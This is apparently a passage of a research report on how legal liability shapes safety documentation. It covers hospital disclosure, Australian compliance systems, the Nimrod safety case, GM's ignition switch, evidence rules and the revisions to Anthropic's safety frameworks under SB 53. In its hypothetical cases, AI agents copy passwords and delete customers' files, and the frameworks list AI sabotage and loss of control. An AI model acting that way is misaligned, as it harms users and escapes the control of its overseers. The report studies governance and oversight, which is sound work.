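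Her interviewees agreed that hospitals used to be secretive. Hospitals began hiring risk managers in the 1970s to handle insurance and claims, and these managers told doctors not to talk to anyone after something went wrong. One recalled that as late as 2000 the advice was to stay away from the patient. By the time of the interviews, most of them urged doctors to tell the patient what had happened. Of those who answered the question, 81 per cent said their hospital had a policy of apologising when its care had been unreasonable.

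Liability was not the only thing that pushed hospitals to be open with patients about errors. The body that accredits most American hospitals began requiring them in 2001 to tell patients about bad outcomes, and some states passed similar laws. Risk managers had also come to believe that openness saved money. At the University of Michigan's hospitals, which started to admit errors and offer compensation, claims fell from 136 in 1999 to 61 in 2006, and the average cost of a lawsuit fell from about $406,000 to $228,000. This before-and-after comparison at one institution does not prove that openness caused the fall, but other hospitals heard about Michigan's approach and copied it.

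The hospitals in the study also learned from being sued. About 86 per cent of respondents said that they often or sometimes used legal complaints to look for safety lessons, and 81 per cent said the same of information from discovery. When a complaint arrives, the risk manager first asks whether the hospital already knew about the incident. If not, someone has to find out why the hospital's reporting system missed it. In one large hospital, defence lawyers posted updates to a shared folder during litigation so that the risk manager could tell the relevant department what needed fixing.

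Schwartz concludes that malpractice litigation does not seriously undermine openness, but some of her evidence fits that conclusion less well. In South Carolina, the law kept doctors' reviews of each other's mistakes out of court but did not protect reviews by nurses. The risk manager of a small hospital there said it did not hold nurse reviews, although they could have been very useful. Another hospital filed state-required incident reports but asked staff to put any further comments on a separate sheet that claimants could not obtain. Two others discussed open lawsuits only in general terms until they gained a federal status that protected such discussions.

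These hospitals evidently decided what to investigate and write down based partly on what a court could order them to hand over. AI developers usually have to rely on the ordinary confidentiality of legal advice to protect such reviews. That gives them a reason to have lawyers direct the review of a failed safeguard, but its findings may then reach fewer engineers.

However, liability is only one cause of silence. Schwartz cites research finding that doctors in New Zealand, which compensates patients without proof of fault, report their errors almost as rarely as American doctors. American doctors also don't report more errors in specialities where lawsuits are uncommon. People also hide mistakes to protect their reputations. An AI developer's staff might therefore remain guarded about a bad test result even if a statute barred its use in court.

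### Compliance systems in large Australian companies

Australia's competition and consumer regulator has spent decades encouraging companies to police themselves, mainly because it cannot do the job alone. In 2003–04 it received 48,724 complaints and inquiries, investigated 634 and took 20 to court. It wanted every large business to have a compliance system, with a senior person in charge, an assessment of where the company might break the law, protection for whistleblowers, staff training, and regular reports to the board. It usually made a company install such a system as a condition of settling a case, and it persuaded courts to consider the system when setting penalties.

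Parker and Nielsen (2006), in *Do Businesses Take Compliance Systems Seriously*, surveyed 999 of Australia's 2,500 largest businesses about their compliance systems. They concluded that most had implemented these systems partially, symbolically and half-heartedly. Businesses that had faced enforcement action had more complete systems than the rest.

Interviews from an earlier stage of the project help explain this. Competition lawyers said that they had been advising clients to set up compliance programmes since at least the mid-1990s, and that many clients now wanted one but did not want to spend much on it. They would buy some training sessions, but not a thorough evaluation of how the business was managed. Kalev and her colleagues found that training was the least effective measure in American workplaces. Training is easy to buy and to show to a regulator, and it does not require anyone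 to give up a profitable practice.

The effect of enforcement is encouraging but limited. The regulator's settlements almost always required a compliance system, so part of the difference may just be companies doing what they had agreed to do. A fuller system also doesn't necessarily mean better conduct. On paper, Australian courts are less deferential than the American judges Edelman and her colleagues studied. They expect a company seeking credit for its programme to show that the programme is substantial, actively implemented and successful. Under that test, a hollow programme would have no legal value, provided the judge could recognise that it was hollow.

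Some of the companies had put a lawyer in charge of compliance, others an accountant, a company secretary or a compliance specialist. Rosen, Parker and Nielsen (2012), in *The Framing Effects of Professionalism*, used the same survey to test whether this choice mattered. With two exceptions, they found little difference, although they had expected a large one. Companies where a lawyer ran compliance saw themselves as facing greater legal risk and tended to have manuals and training programmes. Companies where a compliance specialist ran it had fuller systems. Causation could run in either direction, since a company worried about lawsuits may hire a lawyer, and one that already intends to build a proper system may look for a specialist.

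### Four routes from a lawsuit to daily practice

Together, these studies suggest that a lawsuit can change staff behaviour through money, information, the standing of safety staff and the influence of lawyers.

The cost of a lawsuit changes behaviour only if it falls on someone who can act on it. According to a Jotwell review of Schwartz's later work on police budgets, civil rights suits may fail to bring about reform because of how governments pay for them, and insurance contracts might help. An insurer can demand better training or supervision before it renews a policy. At an AI company, a settlement may come out of a central legal budget and have no effect on the product team that decided to skip a test. The team would have a stronger reason to care if the company charged the settlement to the team's budget or postponed the team's next launch.

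A company can also learn something new from a lawsuit. Schwartz (2015), in *Introspection Through Litigation*, calls this the bright side of being sued. It should matter for chatbot developers, which may store millions of conversations that no employee has read, because a complaint identifies one that ended in harm. Companies can learn much less about catastrophes this way, because near misses rarely lead to lawsuits. In either case, somebody has to collect the information and pass it on, which hospitals seem to do but most police departments do not.

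Lawsuits can raise the standing of staff who want to prevent harm. Hospitals first hired risk managers to keep down the cost of claims. Schlanger's *Operationalizing Deterrence* (2008), a study of how hospitals, a large retailer, and jails and prisons handle claims, found that hospital risk managers had shifted much of their attention to preventing injuries over the previous twenty years. She attributes this partly to their professional society, which had campaigned for members to have a role in patient safety. In 12 of the 25 hospitals in Schwartz's interviews, one person or department was responsible for both legal risk and patient safety. Frontier AI developers already have safety researchers, so liability would have a different effect there. It might give those researchers a stronger argument for delaying a release, because they could point to the money a delay would save.

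It might also transfer some of their authority to lawyers. In another study from 1992, Edelman and two colleagues found that articles in personnel and legal journals greatly exaggerated the risk of lawsuits for unfair dismissal. Both professions gained influence when executives took the risk seriously. Executives respond to the legal risk their advisers describe, so a company can overreact to a minor statute and ignore a serious risk its lawyers have not noticed. But lawyers do not always favour silence or paperwork. Richard Boothman, who led the change at Michigan, had spent years defending doctors and hospitals in court, and he argued that the facts would come out in discovery anyway.

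The routes can work against each other, as when lawyers keep an investigation secret from the engineers. But if safety staff attend the meetings at which lawyers discuss a case, as they do in some of the hospitals, they can learn from the same lawsuit. A company's organisation chart may therefore predict its response better than the size of the claim does.

### How far to trust what people say about themselves

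Much of this evidence comes from people describing their own work. About 8 per cent of the 5,251 people Schwartz surveyed replied, which raises questions about how representative they were, according to a second review on Jotwell. Risk managers who see lawsuits as a source of lessons were probably more likely to answer the survey. Large hospitals accounted for 41 per cent of the respondents but only 9 per cent of the country's registered hospitals. Schwartz did not interview ordinary doctors or nurses, who might have said that they still kept quiet. Hospitals may also have apology policies that doctors don't follow. In her comparison, over 95 per cent of hospitals made some use of litigation data while few police departments did, but this difference may partly reflect who chose to take part.

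Risk managers have a professional interest in believing that lawsuits contain useful lessons and that they apply them, so the hospital figures are probably too high. Companies also have a reason to exaggerate when asked about their compliance systems, but Parker and Nielsen found the systems half-hearted even on the companies' own account, which makes their finding more secure. Schwartz's details about nurse reviews and separate sheets of paper also deserve some weight, because they did not flatter the people who volunteered them.

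Kalev and her colleagues relied on employers to say when each programme began, but took the results from federal reports. Court opinions do not depend on anyone's memory, though they show only how judges explained their decisions. None of these researchers studied an AI developer. Jonas Schuett and colleagues surveyed 51 people in the field in 2023, including academics and staff of leading developers. But they asked which safety practices developers should adopt, not whether fear of a lawsuit had led anyone to adopt them.

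Researchers doing a study like Schwartz's at an AI developer would have to ask who reads a legal complaint when it arrives, whether engineers see what the lawyers find out, and whether a safety researcher has ever used legal risk to win an argument about a release. Staff might be unwilling to answer because of confidentiality agreements or because their employer's lawyers would object while a case was open. Sworn testimony in lawsuits may answer some of these questions. Unlike survey respondents, witnesses cannot simply decline to take part, and the other side can compare their testimony with emails written at the time, but lawyers choose the questions to win a case.

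## Accident inquiries and the gap between safety documents and safety practice

Accident investigators can read an organisation's safety files, interview the people who wrote them and compare both with the wreckage. But they only study cases that ended in an accident, so their inquiries can't show how often safety documents fail. Hindsight also makes a missed warning look more obvious than it was at the time. Inquiries can still show how an organisation came to write about a danger for years without dealing with it.

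An inquiry into a British military aircraft and another into an American car are useful to compare because the legal pressure differed. Regulations required the aircraft's safety documents, much as SB 53 requires a framework, while the carmaker's staff worried about what a jury might read.

### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230, a Royal Air Force reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in mid-air. All 14 people on board died. Fuel had probably overflowed during the refuelling and reached a very hot pipe in a bay that had no fire suppression. The pipe dated from about 1969, and the manufacturers' modifications in about 1979 and 1989 had increased the danger.

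A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for its intended use. British regulations made safety cases compulsory for military aircraft in September 2002. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), by the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave for the UK government, examined the safety case for one such aircraft, the Nimrod. BAE Systems, which had inherited the aircraft's design, wrote the first two parts of the safety case. The Ministry of Defence's Nimrod project team, which was BAE's customer, wrote the third, with the defence company QinetiQ as independent adviser. The work took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to an extract in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of deviance*.

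The hazard that destroyed XV230 had been listed as H73, but nobody had properly assessed it. The executive summary of the *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230* explains that BAE left 40 per cent of the hazards "Open" and 30 per cent "Unclassified", and that H73 was both. At handover meetings in 2004, BAE gave the impression that it had finished the job and deliberately did not disclose how many hazards it had left open. The project team did not read BAE's reports carefully, and QinetiQ signed off the work without reading any of them. The project team then rated H73 "Tolerable".

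Many of those involved assumed that an aircraft with 30 years of successful flying was safe anyway, so they treated the safety case as a form to complete. The engineers and aircrew at the Nimrod's home base took no part in it, and few of them knew it existed. In November 2004, while the work was still going on, a hot-air duct ruptured on another Nimrod, which Haddon-Cave thinks should have been a "wake up call". The ministry was also under pressure to save money. Its logistics organisation aimed to cut costs by 20 per cent between 2000 and 2006, according to the Review's chapter *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction (1998-2006)*.

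In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, Haddon-Cave (2017) described the result as "paper safety" and said that military safety cases in general had the same faults. Consultants padded them to justify their invoices and gave trivial hazards as much space as catastrophic ones. He also recalled the evidence of a former railway inspector, who complained to the inquiry into the 1999 Ladbroke Grove train crash that auditors chased paper trails and seldom asked whether a safety case was adequate. The Illinois act could have the same problem, because its auditors check whether a developer complies with its own framework, and a developer can fully comply with a weak one.

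*Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009) notes with approval that the government accepted 80 of its 84 recommendations. The government also set up an independent airworthiness authority. The Review recommended that the armed forces write their own safety cases, keep them short and give front-line staff a major role. It also recommended renaming them "Risk Cases", so that authors would stop assuming safety from the start. The new name doesn't seem to have caught on, but the Military Aviation Authority's *MASSC*, the current manual on safety cases, has a chapter on common pitfalls that uses the Nimrod as its example.

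Haddon-Cave blames incompetence, complacency and cynicism, among other things, but not fear of lawsuits. The inquiry therefore provides evidence about compulsory documents but little about damages claims. AI developers avoid one of the Nimrod's problems, because they write their own frameworks and their own researchers run many of the tests. But the Nimrod safety case at least had a customer and an adviser who were supposed to check it. In California, nobody has to approve a developer's framework, and the developer profits if its tests show that a model is ready for release.

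### General Motors' ignition switch

General Motors (GM) fitted the Chevrolet Cobalt and several other small cars with an ignition switch that turned too easily. A driver's knee or a heavy key ring could knock it out of position while the car was moving, which cut the engine and power steering and could stop the airbags from inflating in a crash. GM admitted to more than 50 crashes and at least 13 deaths, according to MPR News' *Engineer's 'switch from hell' began GM recall woes* (2014). Its compensation fund later accepted claims for 124 deaths.

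GM did not begin its recall until February 2014, and it hired Anton Valukas, a former federal prosecutor, to find out why. In *Testimony of Anton R. Valukas* (2014), he told a Senate subcommittee that his team had interviewed more than 230 witnesses and collected over 41 million documents. A single engineer had approved the ignition switch even though it was far below GM's own specification. Other engineers knew by 2004 that the cars stalled, but they did not realise that turning the key also disabled the airbags, so they treated stalling as an inconvenience and debated whether a repair was worth the cost. According to Valukas's *Report to Board of Directors of General Motors Company* (2014), GM sent a notice about the stalling to dealers, but not to customers, in February 2005, suggesting that customers take unnecessary items off their key rings.

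In 2006 the engineer who had approved the switch authorised a stronger one but kept the old part number. The switch therefore appeared unchanged, and investigators later spent years trying to understand why cars from 2008 onwards had such different accident records from earlier ones.

GM also trained staff in how to write about safety. In a 2008 presentation, it told them to replace "problem" with "issue, condition, matter" and "defect" with "does not perform to design", according to the ABA Journal's *Did 'corporate speak' and PowerPoint lead to complacency at GM?*. GM warned in the training material that the word "defect" could "be regarded as a legal admission", as Design Engineering's *The 68 words GM engineers shouldn’t use* reports.

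Some of this was good advice. The presentation also told staff to "be factual, not fantastic", according to The Hill's *GM to staff*. CNN (2014) reports that it discouraged phrases such as "unbelievable engineering screw-up" and offered a model sentence about windscreen wipers that ran for three or four seconds and then quit for seven or eight minutes. That sentence is more useful to an engineer than the insult. Discouraging the words "defect" and "safety" is harder to defend. American law gives a carmaker five working days to notify the regulator once it decides that a car has a safety-related defect, and staff who avoid both words will find it harder to tell their superiors that a car has one.

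Aerossurance's *GM Ignition Switch Debacle* reports that Valukas found a number of employees took no notes at critical safety meetings because they believed GM's lawyers did not want any, and that he called this an "urban myth". A mistaken belief about what lawyers want can evidently stop people from taking notes, just as an instruction can. According to Atlanta Black Star's *General Motors Inquiry Cites Years of Negligence Regarding Fatal Defect*, the switch also passed through so many committees that Valukas could not work out who had made the decisions.

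The training came after engineers misjudged the switch in 2004 and 2005, so it cannot explain that mistake, which was technical. But the cautious language and missing notes may help explain why GM took so long to correct it, since each new investigator had less information to work from.

GM's lawyers had much of the information that the engineers needed. Its safety lawyers and litigation lawyers both had representatives on the committees that approved settlements, according to ACC Docket, a journal for company lawyers. But GM judged each case on how much it might have to pay and did not ask whether the cases had a common cause, according to a column quoted in Cooley's *DealBook Column Addresses Role of Counsel*. By 2011 outside lawyers were warning of punitive damages, but the investigation still made little progress. Some lawyers asked why there had been no recall and were told that the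 engineers were "acutely aware" of the issue, according to a review of the lawyers' conduct on Jotwell. Hospitals learned from lawsuits partly because safety staff attended the meetings where lawyers discussed cases. GM's safety lawyers attended such meetings too, but nobody there was responsible for finding a pattern across the cases.

After the recall, 15 employees left GM, and the company disciplined five more and accepted all of Valukas's recommendations, according to General Motors' *GM Receives Extremely ‘Thorough,’ ‘Brutally Tough’ and ‘Deeply Troubling’ Valukas Report* (2014). GM paid the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American car safety regulator, $35 million, the maximum for a related series of violations. The other terms in NHTSA's *Consent Order* (2014) were probably more useful. GM had to disavow parts of the 2008 presentation in its new training,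 and it could no longer delay a recall meeting on the grounds that it hadn't yet found a defect's exact cause or a remedy.

Valukas found incompetence and neglect rather than a cover-up. The Center for Auto Safety's *CAS Letter to GM Investigator Anton Valukas re* (2014) accused him of leaving out evidence that senior managers regarded stalling as a safety defect. According to the ABA Journal, lawyers for the family of Brooke Melton, who died in a Cobalt, said that documents obtained in discovery proved a cover-up. GM was paying Valukas and had an interest in his finding no cover-up, so that finding deserves less trust than his account of the notes and the language, which embarrassed GM. NHTSA also published the presentation itself.

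### Safety work and the safety of work

In *Safety Work Versus the Safety of Work* (2019), the safety researchers Drew Rae and David Provan distinguish safety work from the safety of work, which organisations tend to confuse. Safety work is what people do in the name of safety, such as risk assessments, audits, training and investigations. The safety of work is how well the organisation protects people from harm while it does its actual job. The Nimrod safety case involved four years of safety work but did not make the aircraft safer to fly.

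Rae and Provan argue that organisations do safety work for several reasons, and that only some of it changes the physical conditions people work in. A talk by the chief executive shows staff that the company cares. An audit certificate reassures customers and regulators. Some procedures mainly support the safety department's other procedures. These activities can be sincere and even necessary, because a regulator can't oversee a company that shows it nothing. But they can expand indefinitely without making anyone safer, and the people doing them may never notice, because serious accidents are rare even when the work is ineffective.

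This distinction only partly matches the one between internalised practice and defensive documentation. Defensive documentation is a kind of safety work, but safety work can also be hollow without being defensive. Most of the people who wrote the Nimrod safety case seem to have believed that the aircraft was safe and treated the work as a formality. We therefore have to ask separately whether a document affects what people do and whom it was written for. The first question is usually easier to answer from outside the organisation.

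### Observable signs

An investigator could look for five signs that a safety document affects decisions. The table applies each sign to both inquiries and lists a corresponding question for an AI developer.

| Sign | Nimrod | General Motors | Question for an AI developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The document has changed a decision | The team rated a listed fire hazard "Tolerable" and the fleet kept flying | Outside lawyers' warnings did not speed up the investigation | Which release did a test result delay or alter? |
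| Someone can stop the project | The independent adviser signed off work it had not read | Many committees, but no identifiable decision-maker | Who can block a release, and have they ever done it? |
| Staff record bad news and pass it on | BAE recorded open hazards but did not disclose how many | Some staff took no notes at safety meetings | Do the files include failed tests and disagreements? |
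| Money and staff follow | The project team put a relatively junior person in charge | The investigation made little progress for years | Does the safety team get the people and computing power it asks for? |
| People keep the rule when it is costly | The project team did not follow its own safety plan | An engineer approved a switch below specification | Has a rule ever cost the company a launch date? |

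The last sign is the most informative, because following a rule that requires no sacrifice is consistent with any motive. Recording bad news is not enough by itself. BAE's reports contained the bad news about H73, but this did no good because the people who signed them off had not read them properly.

A developer could also fake most of these signs. It could give its head of safety a veto that exists only on paper, or delay a minor product to build a record of caution. An investigator should therefore ask for specific examples and look at what people wrote at the time.

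### Hard cases

Suppose a developer's lawyers have staff log everything its AI agents do, purely so that the company can defend itself if a customer sues. A year later, an engineer searching the log for something else notices that an agent has been copying passwords, and shuts it down before anyone loses money. The log has prevented an accident, but only by luck, and it is still defensive documentation if everyone then forgets about it again. If the company instead pays someone to check it every morning, and would go on doing so without any threat of a lawsuit, the checking is an internalised practice, whatever the lawyers originally wanted. An investigator therefore has to ask how the company uses the log now.

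Something similar happened at GM in 2013, but the useful record came from the opposing side in a lawsuit. An expert working for the Melton family's lawyer took apart switches from different years and found that they were not the same. His comparison showed GM's staff why their accident data had made no sense, though GM took another ten months to recall the car. Work done purely to win a lawsuit can therefore produce information that saves lives, which is a reason not to treat every document written for a court as waste.

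A safeguard that has never stopped anything is also difficult to judge. If a developer's threshold for biological weapons has never delayed a release, its models may have been harmless, or staff may always have found a reason to pass them. An investigator could run a drill, for instance by giving the safety team a model with a planted dangerous capability and seeing whether the release stops. NHTSA took this approach in its order, which required GM to work through hypothetical cases with the agency. Staff behave better in a drill if they know about it, so a pass is weaker evidence than a failure.

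The signs are weakest as evidence of what a company would do if nobody were watching. A developer might follow a safety rule and delay a launch because reporters and attorneys general were watching that month. The rule would have changed a decision and cost the company money, but the company might drop it once the attention moved on. The best evidence would be an expensive precaution on something outsiders don't normally see, such as an experiment inside the company. A precaution adopted before the legal pressure began, or kept after it ended, would also count.

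### Legal rules that affect candour

GM's staff were right that a court could make the company hand over their notes. In an American lawsuit, discovery covers relevant emails, drafts, chat messages and test results unless a privilege protects them. A researcher who writes "this model is dangerous" in a chat channel may have to explain it under oath years later. William Simon, a law professor, writes in *Wrongs of Ignorance and Ambiguity* that people in business scandals, especially lawyers, try to limit their responsibility by avoiding knowledge and clear statements. The prospect of discovery gives employees more reason to do the same.

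Attorney–client privilege protects confidential communications between a client and a lawyer made to get or give legal advice. In *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981), the Supreme Court held that a company's privilege can cover what ordinary employees tell its lawyers, but not the underlying facts. Suppose an engineer tells the company's lawyer that a monitoring system was off for a week. The other side can't demand an account of that conversation, but it can ask the engineer under oath whether the system was off.

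A related rule protects material that a party prepares because it expects a lawsuit, but it gives less protection to an investigation that the party would have carried out anyway. In 2020 a federal court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a security firm's report on a data breach, even though the bank's lawyers had overseen the work, because the bank would have wanted a similar report for business reasons. The rule therefore gives companies a reason to tailor an investigation to the expected lawsuit, which makes it less useful to engineers.

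The public can sometimes learn from an inquiry even if its interviews stay confidential. GM published Valukas's report, which was marked as privileged, and a federal judge ruled in 2015 that GM could still keep the notes of his interviews confidential. However, GM published the report only after a scandal, when Congress and a regulator were demanding answers.

Another rule, Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, bars claimants from proving negligence, a product defect or the need for a warning by citing measures that the defendant took after the injury. Without it, a carmaker might not fit a stronger switch after a crash, because the victim's lawyer could cite the change as evidence that the old switch was too weak. Courts have applied the rule to policy changes as well as repairs to machines, so it could cover a developer that tightens its framework after an incident.

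The protection is limited. A claimant may use the repair for other purposes, such as contradicting a witness or showing that the precaution was feasible if the defendant disputes that. The rule also covers only repairs made after the claimant's own injury. Suppose an AI agent deletes one customer's files in March, the developer adds a confirmation step in April, and an older version of the agent deletes another customer's files in May. The first customer can't use the April change to prove negligence, but the second can. State courts have their own versions of the rule, and California's does not apply to strict product liability claims.

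Many federal courts also admit the investigation that led to a repair as evidence, even though they exclude the repair itself. A cautious company could respond by fixing the fault quietly and writing as little as possible about why. The stronger ignition switch that GM introduced in 2006 shows how dangerous an untraceable repair can be. It made newer cars safer, but investigators looking into the older ones lost their best clue. There is no evidence that the engineer who made the change was thinking of the courts' rule.

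American law protects candour more strongly after plane crashes. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates the crashes, and claimants cannot use its reports as evidence in a suit for damages, though they can still prove the facts by other means. Legislators could adopt a similar rule for AI incidents, but staff may still stay quiet because they fear their colleagues' judgment as well as a court's, as the study of hospitals showed.

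### The case for thorough documentation

Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) argue in *Catastrophic Liability* that developers can make their models safer and reduce their legal exposure by documenting how they manage risk. A careful company needs good records to prove in court that it was careful, and its staff need them to trace a failure back to the decision that caused it. They want developers to record tests, unexpected behaviour and the reasons for accepting a risk throughout a model's development, not only before its release.

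Kierans and colleagues support this with comparisons to other industries. Aviation authorities require software makers to document each stage of development so that outsiders can check it, and they think this has helped innovation by reducing uncertainty about liability. They also cite research on nuclear power by Decker and Rauhut, who consulted judges, attorneys and insurers and found that thorough governance records can significantly reduce a company's liability and improve its access to insurance.

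The GM case supports part of the argument. A new part number and proper minutes might have led investigators to the switch years earlier. The missing records did not save GM from lawsuits or penalties, so silence protected the company much less than its staff seem to have expected.

The comparisons are weaker evidence that documentation itself improves safety. Aviation also has regulators who read the documents and can ground aircraft, so the records may work only because regulators check them. Insurers and judges can say what documentation would impress them, but that doesn't show it would make a system safer. The Nimrod safety case impressed the people who signed it off. Kierans and colleagues also warn against records that show only superficial compliance. They contrast good nuclear governance with Japan's before the 2011 Fukushima disaster, when formal compliance allowed serious problems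 to persist.

Their legal argument also overstates the effect of voluntary guidance. NIST, the American standards agency, suggests that developers have a plan to halt a system that poses unacceptable risks. Kierans and colleagues conclude that a developer without such a plan has breached its duty of care and is liable for the damage that follows. A jury could, but need not, treat the guidance as evidence of what a reasonable developer does, and the claimant would still have to show that a plan would have prevented the harm.

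Whether documentation reduces liability depends on its contents. Records help a company that found a danger and dealt with it, but hurt one that found a danger and released the model anyway. They may also hurt a company that made a reasonable decision under uncertainty and turned out to be wrong. This last case is the hardest, because we most want to protect that company's candour, and the economic argument against testing applies to it most strongly. Judges who infer care from the mere existence of a procedure, as some did in employment cases, make the problem worse by rewarding records that don't reflect what a company does.

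One response is to give safety documents less weight in court. *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) proposes that courts treat the safeguards built into an AI system as evidence of how much care people took. For example, a court would consider whether the agent could reach the internet as well as whether the framework promised containment. A developer would gain less from a written promise that its engineers had not carried out, but would still need records showing which safeguards were running on the day of the accident.

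Kierans and colleagues want comprehensive records, while Haddon-Cave wants short ones, but they are mostly worried about different failures. Engineers need detailed logs to reconstruct what a system did, and these can run to millions of lines because people search them by computer. The person deciding whether to release a model needs a few pages that list the worst open problems first. BAE's reports were very long, and a single page listing the hazards still open would have shown H73 to everyone at the handover meeting.

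## Comparing developers' safety frameworks before and after they became legally binding

Safety frameworks are public and dated, so readers can compare what developers promised before and after a statute could penalise them for breaking those promises. The clearest dividing line is 1 January 2026, when SB 53 took effect, because the European Union's duties began to apply in August 2025 but without fines for the first year. If the risk of a penalty leads companies to promise less, some frameworks should have become shorter or vaguer around the end of 2025.

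### Revisions made before any penalty applied

Developers had been revising their frameworks for two years by then. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers that have published a framework. The table covers five of the largest through the end of 2025.

| Developer | Versions | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | September 2023, October 2024, March 2025, May 2025 | Replaced fixed testing rules with general ones; added thresholds for AI that speeds up AI research |
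| OpenAI | December 2023, April 2025 | Stopped tracking persuasion; cut four risk levels to two; said it might relax safeguards if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable ones |
| Google DeepMind | May 2024, February 2025, September 2025 | Added recommended security levels, then a threshold for harmful manipulation |
| Meta | February 2025 | First version, covering cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons |
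| xAI | Draft in February 2025, fuller version in August 2025 | Replaced placeholders with actual thresholds |

Some of these revisions strengthened the frameworks and others weakened them. Google DeepMind covered more risks over time, while OpenAI dropped one and allowed itself to relax its commitments if competitors were careless. Neither company risked a penalty for breaking its framework when it made these changes. The law might have prompted xAI's fuller version, which appeared in the month the European duties began to apply. But xAI had also promised a framework at the Seoul summit and was six months late, according to Gallagher's article *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, published by the Midas Project, which monitors AI companies.

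Anthropic has left the best record of changes to its framework, because it keeps old versions online with notes on what it changed. In October 2024, it admitted that it had not fully followed its first policy (Anthropic, 2026). For example, it had finished one round of tests three days late, and some tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out what a model can do. It judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. It then extended the interval between tests from three months to six and concluded that its policies needed more flexibility.

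Anthropic also dropped two fixed commitments in the same period. According to the change log in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), the October 2024 revision removed a rule that tests should leave a sixfold safety margin, because the science could not support such a precise figure. In March 2025 Anthropic withdrew a promise to define the tests for each safety level before building models that needed the level below.

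If SB 53 had been in force and had covered that first policy, Anthropic could have been fined up to $1 million for the three-day delay. Anthropic loosened the rule without facing such a penalty, so looser wording after January 2026 is weak evidence that the law caused the change. Anthropic did face some legal pressure in the earlier period, though. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 about two weeks before the October 2024 revision, so Anthropic had drafted the revision while a stricter law still looked possible.

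### A separate document for the law

On 19 December 2025, less than two weeks before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework. Anthropic was the first major developer to explain how it would comply with the law, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). In its announcement, Anthropic said the document would serve as its framework under SB 53 and other regulations, while its Responsible Scaling Policy would remain voluntary and could go beyond legal requirements.

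The compliance framework covers cyberattacks, sabotage by AI systems, loss of control over them, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It sorts models into tiers by their capabilities in each area and describes how Anthropic approaches safeguards, protects its models from theft and responds to incidents. Gallagher, whose organisation campaigns for stricter rules, calls it significantly thinner than the voluntary policy and says it defines tiers of risk without attaching binding safeguards to them. Anthropic describes it as an evolution of practices it has followed for years. Both descriptions could be accurate, because Anthropic can describe its practices without promising to continue them.

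The law's effect on the text is unusually clear here. Anthropic wrote a new document because a statute required one. It could instead have submitted its existing policy, perhaps with additions, and the state could then have enforced those promises too. When it endorsed the bill, Anthropic had cited such enforcement as a merit, noting that developers would face monetary penalties for breaking the commitments in their frameworks.

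There are ordinary reasons for having two documents. SB 53 defines catastrophic risk by a number of deaths or an amount of damage, while Anthropic's voluntary policy is mainly about threats to civilisation as a whole. SB 53 also requires material that the policy did not contain. But a company lawyer would still have seen an advantage in separating them, since Anthropic could keep making ambitious promises in the voluntary policy while risking penalties only for the document the law requires.

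### What version 3.0 changed

On 24 February 2026, eight weeks after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic replaced the voluntary policy with a very different one. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) had described the policy as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk at an acceptable level. It also set out what would happen if a model needed safeguards that were not ready:

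1. Anthropic would try interim measures that gave the same protection, such as blocking certain answers.
2. If those were inadequate, it would withdraw the model from customers, or delete the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) if it could not secure them against theft.
3. It would pause the training of any equally capable model until its security met the standard.

Under an exception in a footnote, Anthropic could lower its safeguards if another developer reached one of the danger thresholds without equivalent ones. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act.

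Under version 3.0, Anthropic now promises to delay a model in only two situations, both involving a "highly capable" model, roughly one that could double the pace of AI progress. It will delay if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, but cannot yet make a strong argument that the risk is contained. It will also delay if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk, but its own safeguards are worse than theirs. Neither promise covers a close race against competitors with weak safeguards, the situation Anthropic says it rewrote the policy to prepare for.

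Several of Anthropic's former commitments have become recommendations to the whole industry, including security strong enough to stop a well-equipped state from stealing a model. Anthropic says it will work towards them but cannot commit to following them on its own. It kept an unconditional promise to maintain its current safeguards against chemical and biological weapons.

Anthropic also added two kinds of publication. In a Risk Report, due every three to six months, it has to assess the overall risk from its models, including some it uses only internally, and explain why the benefits justify that risk. If the case for going ahead relies heavily on the risk that other developers' models pose anyway, the board must approve the report. A Frontier Safety Roadmap lists goals for future safeguards, and Anthropic describes these goals as "not hard commitments".

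The table compares the two versions of the voluntary policy with the document that binds Anthropic under SB 53.

| Subject | Voluntary policy, version 2.2 (May 2025) | Voluntary policy, version 3.0 (February 2026) | Compliance framework (December 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty under SB 53 for breaking it | None; the law was not yet in force | None, if only the compliance framework counts | Up to $1 million per violation |
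| Risks covered | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; automated AI research; cyberattacks under study | Chemical and biological weapons; sabotage by AI; automated research | Cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; sabotage; loss of control |
| If safeguards are not ready | Interim measures, then withdrawal, deletion or a pause in training | Delay in two situations that depend on competitors | Risk tiers, but no binding safeguards according to Gallagher |
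| Protection of models from theft | Stricter standards as models reach higher thresholds | Current standard kept; stricter ones recommended to the industry | A description of Anthropic's measures |
| Reporting | Summaries of test and safeguard reports with each release | Risk Reports every three to six months | A description of how Anthropic responds to incidents |

Anthropic's binding compliance framework covers more kinds of risk than version 3.0 of its voluntary policy. Anthropic cut the voluntary policy to the dangers it considered most important, removing radiological and nuclear weapons and references to cyber operations. It still had to address a wider set of risks for the state, and the compliance framework includes everything it removed. However, the voluntary policy is more demanding about when to hold a model back, even after the rewrite.

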